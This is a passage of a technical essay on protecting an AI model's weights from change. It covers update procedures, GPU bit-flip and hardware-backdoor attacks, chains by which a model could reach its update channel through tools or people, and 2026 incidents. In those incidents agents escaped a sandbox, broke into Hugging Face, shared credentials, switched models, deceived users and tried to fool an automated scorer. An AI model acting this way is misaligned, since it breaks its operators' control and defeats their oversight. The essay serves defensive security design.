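The procedure has two defences against this. The chip beside the weight store checks the developer's signature after the file has left the station, so the check fails if the file was changed on the station. The reader in step 9 shares nothing with the station, so malware there can't hide what was written. If the operator instead read the store back through the station, as the engineers at Natanz did with their controllers, the malware could hide it.

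Signatures gave limited protection against Stuxnet at Natanz. Windows accepted some of its components because they carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

### Repairing a dangerous model in time

Each of the ten steps delays repairs as well as attacks. European law increasingly favours fast updates. The duties ENISA lists under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act include timely security updates and, where appropriate, automatic ones. ENISA also expects AI tools that find software flaws to increase the number of patches manufacturers have to issue. For a manufacturer with 100,000 doorbells in use, ten minutes of hands-on work on each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of one person's working time, excluding travel. An online update could reach most of them in a day.

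The same speed spreads mistakes. The National Academies' workshop record *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017) reports two medical examples from a speaker named Fu. At a Rhode Island hospital, antivirus software wrongly classified an essential Windows file as malicious. The admission system stopped, and the hospital turned away everyone except patients with gunshot wounds. His other example is the pacemaker. Before wireless updates, a doctor changed a setting by pushing a needle through the patient's armpit and turning a dial on the device. A remote attacker could not do this, but few patients would prefer it to wireless updates.

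A rough comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the yearly chance of tampering that the lock would prevent, H the harm from it, f the number of dangerous faults discovered each year, D the extra days each repair takes, and c the harm per day of waiting. The lock is worth having if

p · H > f · D · c

In an invented example, the lock adds three days of delay to each of four faults a year, at $10,000 a day, for a yearly cost of $120,000. If tampering would cost $20 million, the lock is worth its cost if its chance of preventing an attack in a given year is above 0.6 per cent. An operator can learn from experience how often faults occur and how long the delays last, but the chance of preventing an attack is mostly guesswork, and a small error in it can reverse the answer.

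The operator can lower c by making it easy to stop the model while keeping it hard to change. One person on call could have the authority to switch the service off or turn on a filter, since neither action can install anything. The operator could also keep the previous approved version in a second locked store, with a physical selector between the two. Switching versions doesn't help if both have the fault, and switching the service off isn't a solution where people depend on it from minute to minute. In the text on dual authorisation that Thiergart and colleagues quote, NIST tells organisations for the same reason to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

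### Approving a change before anyone needs it

Much of the delay comes from deciding whether to allow a change, and some of that work can be done in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is a poor fit for a neural network that the manufacturer plans to retrain regularly. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

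Suppose a hospital uses a network that detects tumours in scans. The plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that, on a fixed set of test images, the new version finds at least as many tumours as the current one and raises no more false alarms. A version that passes this test can go to hospitals straight away, but one built to detect a different disease needs a new review.

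An operator of isolated AI systems could agree on a similar plan with the developer. It might cover retraining that makes the model refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request, list the tests the new version has to pass, and name the people on call to open the channel. Steps 1 to 10 would all still happen, but nobody would have to debate step 4 during an urgent update.

The plan has to define its limits by test results rather than by the size of the change to the weights, since even a small adapter can alter behaviour a great deal. The plan helps only with problems that somebody foresaw, and the most alarming behaviour in a general-purpose model may well be of a kind that no plan mentions. In that case, only the slow route is available. Because the plan is only a rule about when people may turn the key, it also can't stop someone who has stolen the key.

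### When developer, operator and regulator disagree

Under the division that NIST describes, the developer can block an update by refusing to sign it, and the operator can block it by refusing to open the channel. Neither can change the model alone, which seems right for routine updates. The arrangement fails when one of them is wrong and won't reconsider. An operator may keep a dangerous version because retesting is expensive, or a developer may stop supporting a model that a hospital still relies on.

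To resolve such disputes, a regulator could hold a third key, with any two of the three enough to authorize an update. The developer and the regulator could then approve a safety fix that the operator refuses, but installing it would still require access to the servers in the operator's building. For that, the regulator would need a court order or an inspector with a right of entry, and it could use either without holding a key. The regulator and the developer could also use their two keys to install weights that make the system report on the operator's customers. If all three had to sign instead, any one of them could block an urgent repair.

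It is probably better to let the regulator order a model switched off, but let only the other two change it. Switching a model off can do harm, but it can't give the model new aims. This division also leaves one fewer set of keys for an intruder to steal, and fewer people that an outsider or the running system itself could talk into signing.

Whoever controls the root keys has final control over updates, however the other signing keys are divided. In The Update Framework, a role can delegate limited authority, such as over certain files, and revoke it at any time. A developer that holds all the root keys can therefore give the operator or the regulator a signing key and later have it revoked. For an agreement that no party can cancel alone, the parties must share the root keys under a threshold rule before the first server ships. The agreement should also provide for the developer going out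 of business, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy of its key with a third party that may release it only on proof of insolvency. Without such a provision, the hospital could not get faults in its model fixed for as long as it keeps the machine.

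## Weight changes that do not pass through the update channel

The ten-step procedure controls what people write to the Llama server's weights through the update channel, but the weights can also change in other ways. Isolation prevents those changes only if the designer knows every write path, something outside the processor's control interrupts each one, and no fault alters the stored weights. Researchers have already caused such faults on ordinary graphics processors, using programs that read memory rather than write to it.

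### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The effect of a bit flip depends almost entirely on which bit it hits. FP16, a common 16-bit number format, has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number m between 0 and 1,023. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.0234375, which is 2⁻⁶ × 1.5, has a sign bit of 0, exponent bits of 01001 (e = 9), and fraction bits of 1000000000 (m = 512).

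| Bit that flips | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0234528 | Up by 0.07 per cent |
| Sign bit | −0.0234375 | Reversed |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.0000916 | Divided by 256 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,536 | Multiplied by 65,536 |

A layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and a single weight of 1,536 can swamp all the others. Any weight between −2 and 2 has 0 as its highest exponent bit, so the huge jump requires a flip from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama release uses a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. The doorbell's weights are 8-bit whole numbers with no exponent, so a flip changes one by at most 128 steps in a range of 256. That can be a large error in that weight, but it is much less likely to wreck the network.

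### How reading one row can change another

Accelerator memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. To read a number, the memory opens the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Manufacturers have added circuits meant to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers keep finding access patterns that get past them.

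A key switch on the write-enable line cannot prevent these changes, because they occur without a write request. The contents of the store change while K and W both stay at 0.

### Experiments on graphics processors

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Their program had only an ordinary user's rights on a card it shared with the victim, and error correction was off. They found eight flips in four banks (sections of the memory) after testing each bank for about 30 hours.

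They then used four of these flips against five image-recognition networks with FP16 weights. Two landed on the highest exponent bit and reduced the accuracy of one network from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two landed on fraction bits and made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 random placements, but with one of the damaging flips, eight placements were enough for an average loss of over 99 per cent of the original accuracy.

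A bit flip outside the weights can still affect a model's output. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program may use. By corrupting their own program's entries, they gained read and write access to everything in the GPU's memory. They could then have replaced the weights, but instead they changed a single branch in NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of the networks they tested from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were intact, so comparing them with the developer's file would have found nothing wrong. Page-table access would not open a separately locked store of weights, but it would still let an intruder alter the code that computes with them.

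Both attacks assumed that error correction was off. NVIDIA recommends switching it on, which worked well at first, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that it is no longer enough. The A6000's error correction appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct any single flip in the block and detect any two. With error correction off, the researchers caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards from the A4000 to the A6000. On the A6000, roughly one bit in 75,000 flipped.

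With error correction on, tests of four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one per hour of testing. Each one crashes the card. One more error escaped detection. Three flips in the same block can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the card "corrects" a fourth bit and keeps running with wrong data. Lin and colleagues used these errors to take control of the host computer. Where the host lacked a common memory protection, even some of the detected errors were enough, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one.

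| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000, error correction off | Access gained | Shown with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | None beyond the flips themselves | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | All of the card's memory, then the host | No |
| GPUThor | About 114,000 | The same | Yes |

Error correction takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 1 GB for the Llama weights. In the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Operators therefore have a reason to leave it off, and GPUBreach found that two cloud companies rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

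These findings all concern one generation of workstation cards. The GPUHammer tests caused no flips on an A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory, and the GPUThor tests caused none on an A30 or on several newer cards. Those cards may be better protected, or the tests' access patterns may not suit them. The number of known flips per gigabyte on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, so a negative result from one set of patterns is weak evidence that a card is safe.

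### Corruption, degradation and chosen change

A stray particle or a failing memory cell can flip a bit at random, without an attacker. Only one of the 16 bits in an FP16 weight changes its value enormously when flipped, so most such flips would go unnoticed.

To degrade a model deliberately, an attacker needs a program running on the same card and a weak memory cell that lines up with the right bit of some weight. The attacker needs hardly any knowledge of the model. GPUHammer moved the victim's memory by random distances until a bit flip seriously degraded the model. In an earlier simulation that GPUHammer cites, almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to such a flip.

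It is much harder to make a model behave in a particular new way while everything else appears normal. The attacker has to know the weights, calculate which few bits would produce the change, and flip only those. The calculation is evidently feasible. According to *PrisonBreak* (2024), at most 25 chosen flips can make a language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* that a small number of flips made language models praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi, or cast doubt on climate science, with limited effect on other topics. They assume the attacker has downloaded the model's weights and can cause the necessary flips.

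That last assumption is demanding, because a particular bit can flip only if it sits on a weak cell. *TFL* (2026), which allows up to 50 flips, first mapped about 5.5 million weak cells in its test machine's memory and then had to get the right weights placed on them. Anyone planning this against the Llama server can use their own computer to calculate which bits to flip, since Meta publishes the weights. If a model's weights are secret, the attacker would have to steal them first. However, an attacker who gets as far as GPUBreach did has write access to the whole memory and no longer needs precise flips in the weights, because installing an adapter would be easier.

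### Could a model do this with text alone?

None of these experiments tested a model that only outputs text. In the attacks on real memory, a person ran a specially written program on the machine. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes a remote trigger for bit flips in language-model weights, but the attacker first gains remote access to the victim's machine and runs an attack program on it.

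A rough calculation suggests that ordinary inference is far from causing bit flips. An A6000 can read about 768 GB per second, so one pass over the Llama model's 16 GB takes about 21 milliseconds. That is close to the card's refresh period, which GPUHammer measured at 23 milliseconds, so inference opens each row of weights perhaps a few times between refreshes. The weakest cell in the paper's tests flipped only after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. The model's text influences some memory traffic, such as writes to the key-value cache, but the accelerator's on-chip caches absorb many repeated reads. It is hard to see how a choice of words could increase the number of openings by a factor of a thousand or more.

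This estimate covers one card and one model, and Nethammer is a reason not to treat it as proof. That attack, which Yan and colleagues cite, caused bit flips through network traffic alone, without running any code on the target. A chatbot's answers also become network traffic, though presumably far less than Nethammer needed. Still, the example shows that keeping an attacker's code off the machine does not by itself rule out bit flips.

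A model that may run its own programs on the accelerator that holds its weights has the same access as the GPUHammer attacker, who needed only an ordinary user's rights. If it can also read the weight file, it could in principle work out which bits to flip. Confidential computing would not help much. It reserves the whole card for one customer, which keeps other customers' programs out of its memory, but the model's programs would belong to that customer. A simple and fairly cheap remedy is to run code that the model writes on a different machine, or at least without access to the accelerator.

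### What the evolved radio does and does not support

A list of write paths contains only the effects that its author thought of. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an effect that nobody had listed. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. A search program varied the connections between transistors on a programmable board, measured the output of each variant, and bred new variants from the best. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver. Instead of generating its own signal, it used the board's wiring as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

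The search had no information about radio waves, and no circuit diagram of the board would have included them. The circuit is therefore evidence that optimisation can exploit unlisted physical effects. It does not show that a running system can change its stored configuration, because the circuit only received a signal and did not rewrite its own connections. Rowhammer is a better example for the premise about write paths. Memory chips were on sale for years before researchers showed that reading one row could alter another, and a proof about what each instruction writes, like the one for CASU, would not have covered that effect.

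The search also had something that a frozen model lacks. It tried a variant on the real hardware, measured what happened, and kept what worked. A text-only model with fixed weights gets no measurement of the memory it runs on. It would have to hit on a harmful pattern by chance, and could not tell if it had. For such a model this reply seems right. (Training is itself a search with feedback, and might in principle favour weights that exploit a quirk of the hardware, but ordinary training does not reward flipping bits.)

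The reply is much weaker for an agent that runs code and saves notes. Its weights stay fixed, but it can try a program, look at the result, and write down what to try next. It may even be able to detect bit flips by timing its program. GPUThor reports that its program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the A6000 corrected an error during the run, and it used this delay to tell when a flip had occurred. An operator can watch the card's count of corrected errors for sudden increases, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so it is an early warning at best.

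### Forgotten ports

Some unlisted paths are hardware connections left open by mistake. If nobody disables the doorbell's debug port before sale, anyone with a probe can rewrite all 50,000 weights, regardless of what the firmware updater checks.

Some server boards connect the remote-administration computer to the main processor's debug port so that engineers can diagnose crashes remotely. An intruder who takes over that computer can use the debug port too, so a designer who lists the port as requiring physical access is mistaken. The same would be true of a debug port on the weight store if it were wired this way.

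To look for write paths that bypass the update channel, an inspector can trace every conductor that reaches the weight store's write circuitry, then attempt a write through each connector while the key is in the locked position. This won't find a path that someone has deliberately hidden inside a chip.

### Chips altered before delivery

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a dishonest chip designer or factory that splits a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts at most three of the model's neurons (units that each compute one number in a layer's output) to give unusually high values when a trigger, such as a small red square, appears in an image. A tiny circuit in the chip detects those values, and a second circuit then pushes the final scores towards the answer the attacker wants.

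Neither the model nor the altered chip has much effect without the other. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the model in the simplest version misclassified every triggered image when it ran on the altered chip, but less than 1 per cent of them on its own. Two standard scanners for tampered models found nothing. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1 per cent of the chip's area, too little to stand out from normal manufacturing variation. The tests covered only image classifiers, but Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's co-authors, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to work on language models too.

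In HAMLOCK, the chip changes the outputs but not the stored weights, so W(t₁) = W(t₀). Reading back the weights reveals the attack only if the factory had altered the neurons, because the fingerprint then differs from the developer's. If the developer's file already contained the altered neurons, the fingerprints match.

A dishonest factory could also attack the lock itself. The key switch's gate should compute W = K AND R. One more small circuit would turn this into

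W = (K OR T) AND R

where T becomes 1 when a secret pattern of data passes through the chip. With the key removed, K is 0 and the lock passes every ordinary test, but anyone who can send the pattern and a write request can open the channel. Amgain and colleagues did not build this. They do point to documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips and in secure-boot modules, and they acknowledge that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely observed.

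### Encrypted but not authenticated

Encryption can leave a write path open even if the key is perfectly safe. Naskar, in *TESSERA*, proposes a chip design for phones and similar devices, where the main processor and the AI accelerator share one memory. The weights sit in that memory in encrypted form, and a circuit decrypts them on the way to the accelerator. The method combines the weights M with a stream of secret bits S:

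C = M XOR S

The accelerator recovers M by computing C XOR S, so flipping one bit of C in memory flips only the same bit of M. An attacker who can't read any weights can therefore still flip a weight's highest exponent bit, which makes the 0.0234 in the earlier example decrypt to 1,536 without raising an alarm. An attacker who already knows M, because the model is public, can replace C with C XOR M XOR M′, which decrypts to M′, a set of weights the attacker is free to choose.

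Naskar calls this "a security-critical gap". He describes an attacker with physical access to the memory, but an intruder who controls the main processor could presumably make the same change, since that processor shares the memory. His proposed fix adds a short authentication code, computed with a separate secret key, to each 64-byte piece of the weights. It also adds a tree of hashes whose top value stays in a protected part of the chip. Any mismatch would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator. He leaves the full design and its timing to future work. The rest of Tessera is also still a design, so the gap is not yet in any product.

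### Error correction, repeated hashing and mask ROM

Error correction handles accidental changes to weights well, but it protects poorly against anyone who can write to memory. The hardware computes new check bits each time a program writes data, so weights written through a forgotten port also have valid check bits. The bits only show whether the data has changed since the last write.

Repeated hashing compares the whole weight store with the approved version at regular intervals. It catches a change of even one bit, whatever caused it, but only at the next check. At 1 GB per second, reading and hashing the Llama weights takes 16 seconds. If a check finishes every minute, a flipped weight stays in use for about 30 seconds on average, and an attacker who restores the original bits before the next check goes undetected. Authentication codes like those that Naskar sketches would remove that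 delay by checking each piece of the weights as the accelerator reads it.

The hashing also has to run somewhere an intruder can't reach, since Triton disabled the controller's own memory check. An ordinary accelerator has no separate component that can read its memory, so the check would have to run on the same processor that the intruder may control. The check has to cover the code as well as the weights, because a hash of the weights alone would have missed GPUBreach's change to the arithmetic library.

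Mask ROM has no stored charge to disturb, and its contents can't be overwritten. A circuit can still misread it, for instance during a voltage drop, but the stored value doesn't change and the next read is correct. The HC1's rewritable memory lacks this protection.

| Change | Error correction | Repeated hashing by a separate reader | Mask ROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stray flip | Corrects it | Detects it at the next check | Prevents it |
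| Several flips in one block | Detects two, may miss three | Detects them at the next check | Prevents them |
| Write through a forgotten port | No help | Detects it at the next check | Prevents it |
| Altered bits in encrypted weights | No help if the change arrives as a normal write | Detects them at the next check | Prevents them |
| Chip that alters the outputs | No help | No help | No help |

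The best protection against disturbance for an isolated store is probably its layout. Bits flip only near rows that a program opens repeatedly, so programs that use the rest of the machine's memory can't disturb a store in its own memory chips. If the arithmetic circuits also read the weights in a fixed order that no program can change, nothing can open one row thousands of times between refreshes. A locked store needs separate memory anyway, so most of this adds little cost.

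To detect altered chips, Bhunia recommends inspecting the finished silicon for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. An operator could also send a sample of requests to hardware from another manufacturer and compare the answers, although this would expose a backdoor only if the sample contained the trigger. Buyers of mask-ROM chips depend most heavily on the factory, because it makes the circuits and writes the weights, and nobody can correct either afterwards.

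## Whether a system can reach the update channel through its tools or through people

A system that cannot disturb its own memory might still get its weights changed through the update channel if its outputs can influence the machines and people that operate the channel. One component can alter another if what it sends or writes can change what the other later does. A system can reach its weight store if a chain of components, each able to alter the next, leads from one that takes in the system's outputs to the store.

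Under the arbitrary-code test, every device that the processor can take over already counts as part of the processor. Assessing whether the system can reach the update channel extends the same search to other computers and to staff.

A chain works even if its links open at different times, as long as they open in the right order. Suppose the technician turns the Llama server's key for 16 seconds once a month, so the channel is open 0.0006 per cent of the time. An intruder who needs a live connection from one end of the chain to the other has almost no chance. But a file that someone alters on the 3rd can sit in a code repository until the update station fetches it on the 20th, and then on the station until the technician installs it on the 28th.

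### Six components and seven links

Suppose the operator uses the Llama model as a coding assistant. A separate machine, the tool runner, executes the code that the model writes. The company's code repository holds its software, including the script that the update station runs to install new weights. In this example, the chip beside the weight store doesn't yet check signatures.

| Link | What makes it possible | A chain that survives if this link is removed |
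|---|---|---|
| Model → tool runner | The runner executes the model's code | None |
| Tool runner → office network | The runner is connected to that network | Runner → repository → station → store |
| Tool runner → repository | The assistant has a key for submitting code | Runner → network → repository → station → store |
| Office network → repository | Staff computers can change the code | Runner → repository → station → store |
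| Office network → update station | Support staff log in to the station remotely | Runner → repository → station → store |
| Repository → update station | The station runs a script from the repository | Runner → network → station → store |
| Update station → weight store | The station writes while the key is turned | None |

Only two of the seven removals break every chain. Removing the link from the model to the tool runner leaves the operator without a coding assistant, and removing the link from the station to the store prevents anyone from installing an update.

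The practical choice is to remove the links into the update station from both the network and the repository. The station then runs a fixed script that someone has reviewed, and a technician brings the weight file on a drive. The assistant keeps its tools, and updates are still possible.

The drive is a new link, though, because the file on it may have passed through the office network. With the signature check from the ten-step procedure, someone who controls the drive or the station can block an update but can't supply their own weights. A chain would then have to reach the developer's machines before the update is signed to get chosen weights installed, for instance through training code that the model wrote.

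The problem is visible only when someone follows the seven links from end to end. An engineer who checked them one by one might find each reasonable. Support staff need to log in to machines, for example, and a coding assistant has to be able to submit code.

### What the system starts with

A system that only outputs text cannot use any chain in the table, because it has no tool runner. To reach the update channel, it needs a person or a program that acts on what it writes. The operator can list these programs fairly easily, but the people are harder to identify.

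A system that can run code starts one link further along, at the tool runner, and its reach from there depends on what the runner can contact. A runner that can contact a server that accepts unguarded update requests, like the badly configured vLLM server described earlier, could change the weights directly. The six-component example is already much better protected than that server.

A system with administrative credentials may be able to reach the update channel without exploiting a vulnerability. Operators can sensibly give an agent such credentials to handle tedious work like restarting servers and installing patches. If the agent's account can log in to the update station, the only remaining link is the one from the station to the store. Anyone assessing what the system can reach should therefore start from everything the credentials give access to, whatever task the operator issued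 them for.

| System | Where its chain starts | Shortest chain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A reader who acts on the text | Technician → station → store |
| Can run code | The tool runner | Runner → repository → station → store |
| Has administrative credentials | Any machine the credentials open | Station → store |

All three end with the technician turning the key, so the operator has to worry about what is on the station at that moment.

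### The Jeep's second chip

Designers often put a separate chip between a system that outsiders can contact and one that must stay safe. Whether the chip protects the second system depends on who can reprogram it. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes such a chip in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

The car's entertainment unit ran the radio and display and had a mobile connection. Its main chip could send messages on the vehicle network, which links the engine, brakes and steering, only through a second chip in the unit. The main chip could make the second chip send messages from a built-in list, most with fixed contents, but had no command for sending arbitrary messages. This separation looks reasonable on a circuit diagram.

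However, the main chip could also install new firmware on the second chip, which accepted it without a signature. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out how the original firmware worked, then wrote a modified version that passed on any message they liked. Installing it took about 25 seconds, including a restart. The researchers found a way to start the update without the USB stick that owners normally used, so nobody had to be in the car.

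They could also do it from far away, because the entertainment unit accepted commands without authentication from any device on the same carrier's mobile network. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St Louis. The attack went from the mobile network to the main chip, then to the second chip, and then to the vehicle network, where the researchers' messages could affect the engine, brakes and steering.

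Carmakers had dismissed earlier demonstrations because the researchers had physical access to the cars. They assumed that an attacker without that access could not complete every step of the attack. The recall that followed the Jeep research covered 1.4 million vehicles.

### What a lock on the second chip would have changed

If the write-enable line for the second chip's program memory had run through a switch under the dashboard, the main chip could not have installed the modified firmware while the switch was open. An intruder could still have changed the radio station, turned up the volume or read the car's location, because those functions didn't depend on the second chip's firmware. The intruder could have sent only the built-in messages on the vehicle network.

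The lock would have to be on the memory, not on the cable between the two chips. The cable was a single serial line that carried both firmware updates and everyday messages, so locking it would also have stopped the unit from working normally. Locking updates at the cable would have required a second cable for the everyday messages.

Even with a lock on the memory or a signature check, an intruder might still have been able to control the second chip. Valasek and Miller noticed several apparent memory errors in the code that handled everyday messages. Errors of this sort can let an attacker take control of a chip with a malformed message. They didn't need these errors and never tested them. If the errors were exploitable, an intruder could have changed what the second chip did while it was running, without rewriting its stored firmware. The change would have disappeared at the next restart,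 but the car could have crashed before then.

The lock would still have been worth having. The intruder would have had to use a method that might have worked instead of one that did, and repeat the attack after every restart. The lock would also have required little extra effort, since someone with a USB stick was usually in the car for an update anyway.

The chip that checks signatures on the isolated Llama server is similarly exposed, because it reads files from the update station and a malformed file could exploit an error in it. Its firmware therefore also needs a lock, and the code that reads files should be as simple as possible. An intruder who controlled the chip would still have to wait for the technician to turn the key, and the separate read-back should then reveal the altered weights.

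### What agents reached in 2026

In several events in 2026, AI agents crossed links like those in the example. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how, in the same month, an agent placed an altered software package in an internal store under a trusted name, though there was no evidence that any other job ran it. In February, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking him after he rejected its code.

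An agent can follow such a chain without aiming at anything beyond its task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* describes a Claude model that repeatedly tried to give up on an exercise that had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then entered an outside organisation's computer, which it mistook for part of the exercise. An operator who asks only whether a model would want to change its weights may miss this kind of route.

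None of these events shows a system reaching its own weights. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in its research infrastructure. The service they had been working in runs both training and evaluation jobs, so in a broad sense they got into systems that training uses. That is different from access to the program that computes new weights or to the files that hold them. OpenAI's description of what the agents did to its infrastructure doesn't mention weights.

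According to its description of the response, staff had locked down the weights of the research models involved by 23 July and later moved them to restricted storage. A cautious company would do this whether or not an agent had touched the files, so these steps aren't evidence of whether one had.

METR and Redwood Research (2026), two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, but their investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* cites a report from September that the two companies were still working through a very large number of incidents. So there is no official finding on whether any agent read or altered its own weights.

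Another case is closer to self-modification in its effects. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the security company Irregular saw agents change the model they ran on without being told to. Switching models doesn't require changing any weights. Similarly, an intruder could leave the locked weight store alone and send customers' requests to an altered copy. If an agent can edit the setting that names its model, it may no longer be using the model that the lock protects.

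### Why long chains are weaker than they look

A chain with many guarded links may not be safe, even though an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose a chain has four guards, and an attempt to pass any one of them succeeds one time in ten. If every attempt had to start from the beginning, only one in 10,000 would get all the way through.

But an attacker can usually build on earlier successes. For example, an attacker who finds a password can use it again the next day. This makes it possible to work on one guard at a time, which takes about ten attempts per guard, or 40 in all.

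The agents in the July incident kept their successes by sharing passwords and tools on an improvised message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the investigators' count of 1,200 agents that exchanged messages there, 700 of which joined the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access across several clusters.

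Instructions reduce the risk but do not remove any link in the path to the update channel. In OpenAI's later tests, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. But if one agent in ten would otherwise have tried, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 1,000, and a group of 1,200 would probably include at least one.

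Physically breaking a link affects this arithmetic differently. If the update station has no network connection, the chance of getting into it over the network is zero on every attempt. This is the best argument for spending money on one physical break instead of several more software guards. The argument applies only to the links that the break removes, and in the six-component example people can still carry things across the gap.

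### People as links

Suppose the technician gets an error message on the update station, the most sensitive computer in the building, asks the Llama model how to fix the error, and pastes the answer into the command line. The model in this example only outputs text, but the technician has run its code, just as a tool runner would.

This adds two links to the example, from the model to the technician and from the technician to the station, so removing the tool runner no longer breaks every chain. The new chain exists even if nobody deceives the technician. The model's advice may be honest but wrong, or it may repeat something an outsider planted in a document the model read.

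A person can also leave a link open by doing nothing. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a security evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that any agent talked the staff into waiting. The staff had an explanation that seemed harmless, and stopping the run would have interrupted their work.

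OpenAI has since changed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This still depends on having a working way to stop the activity. Tom's Hardware reports that in September an alert about a training run reached a person within about 18 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

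An isolated update channel is safer by default. With a spring-loaded key switch, the channel stays disconnected until someone turns the key, so the weights don't change if the technician is busy, confused or asleep. In both OpenAI cases, by contrast, the activity continued until someone stopped it. The remaining risk arises when someone deliberately decides to install an update.

### Does human approval break the chain?

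People who rely on human approval point out that a technician can refuse a system's recommendation, ask a colleague about it, or check it against the test results, whereas a program carries out any valid command it receives. On this view, the system can't reach the update channel through a person, because nothing it writes can make that person approve an update.

The opposing view is that the definition of reach doesn't require force, and a recommendation can change what a technician does. A second approver makes the chain longer and slower, but both approvers still act on text they read.

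The disagreement is easier to settle if the decision is written as

D = g(e, m)

where e is the evidence about the new version, such as test results, m is whatever the running system has written to the approver, and g is the way the approver decides. Approval breaks the chain if D stays the same for every possible m. This is a version of the arbitrary-code test for people, with arbitrary text in place of arbitrary code.

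Nobody can show that a particular technician would pass this test, because people don't know how they would react to an argument they haven't heard. But an organisation can keep m from the approvers, for example by having them work from the testing team's report and forbidding them to discuss the update with the running model. Approval under those rules breaks the chain, while approval by someone who has been talking to the model about its replacement only adds a link to it.

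The evidence also has to be free of the system's influence. AI developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers. If the running model grades the tests of its successor, its output is part of e, and keeping m away from the approvers achieves little. Current findings suggest that this is a more urgent worry than influence on the approvers. When OpenAI examined how its agents had tried to hide their cheating, it found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The investigators told Forlini that most of the agents' effort had gone into convincing the automated scorer that their answers were legitimate.

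Agents could still deceive people. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and some form of deception. METR collected cases that had come to light, so the counts don't measure how often agents deceive people.

### How persuasive are current systems?

If approvers do read what the system writes, the chance that they follow a bad recommendation depends on how persuasive the system is. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which participants took an online quiz and earned more for correct answers. During the quiz, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them and argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders also earned more if they succeeded.

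Participants, who stood to lose money by being wrong, chose the answer the AI argued for about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it about 46 per cent of the time with the AI and about 35 per cent with humans.

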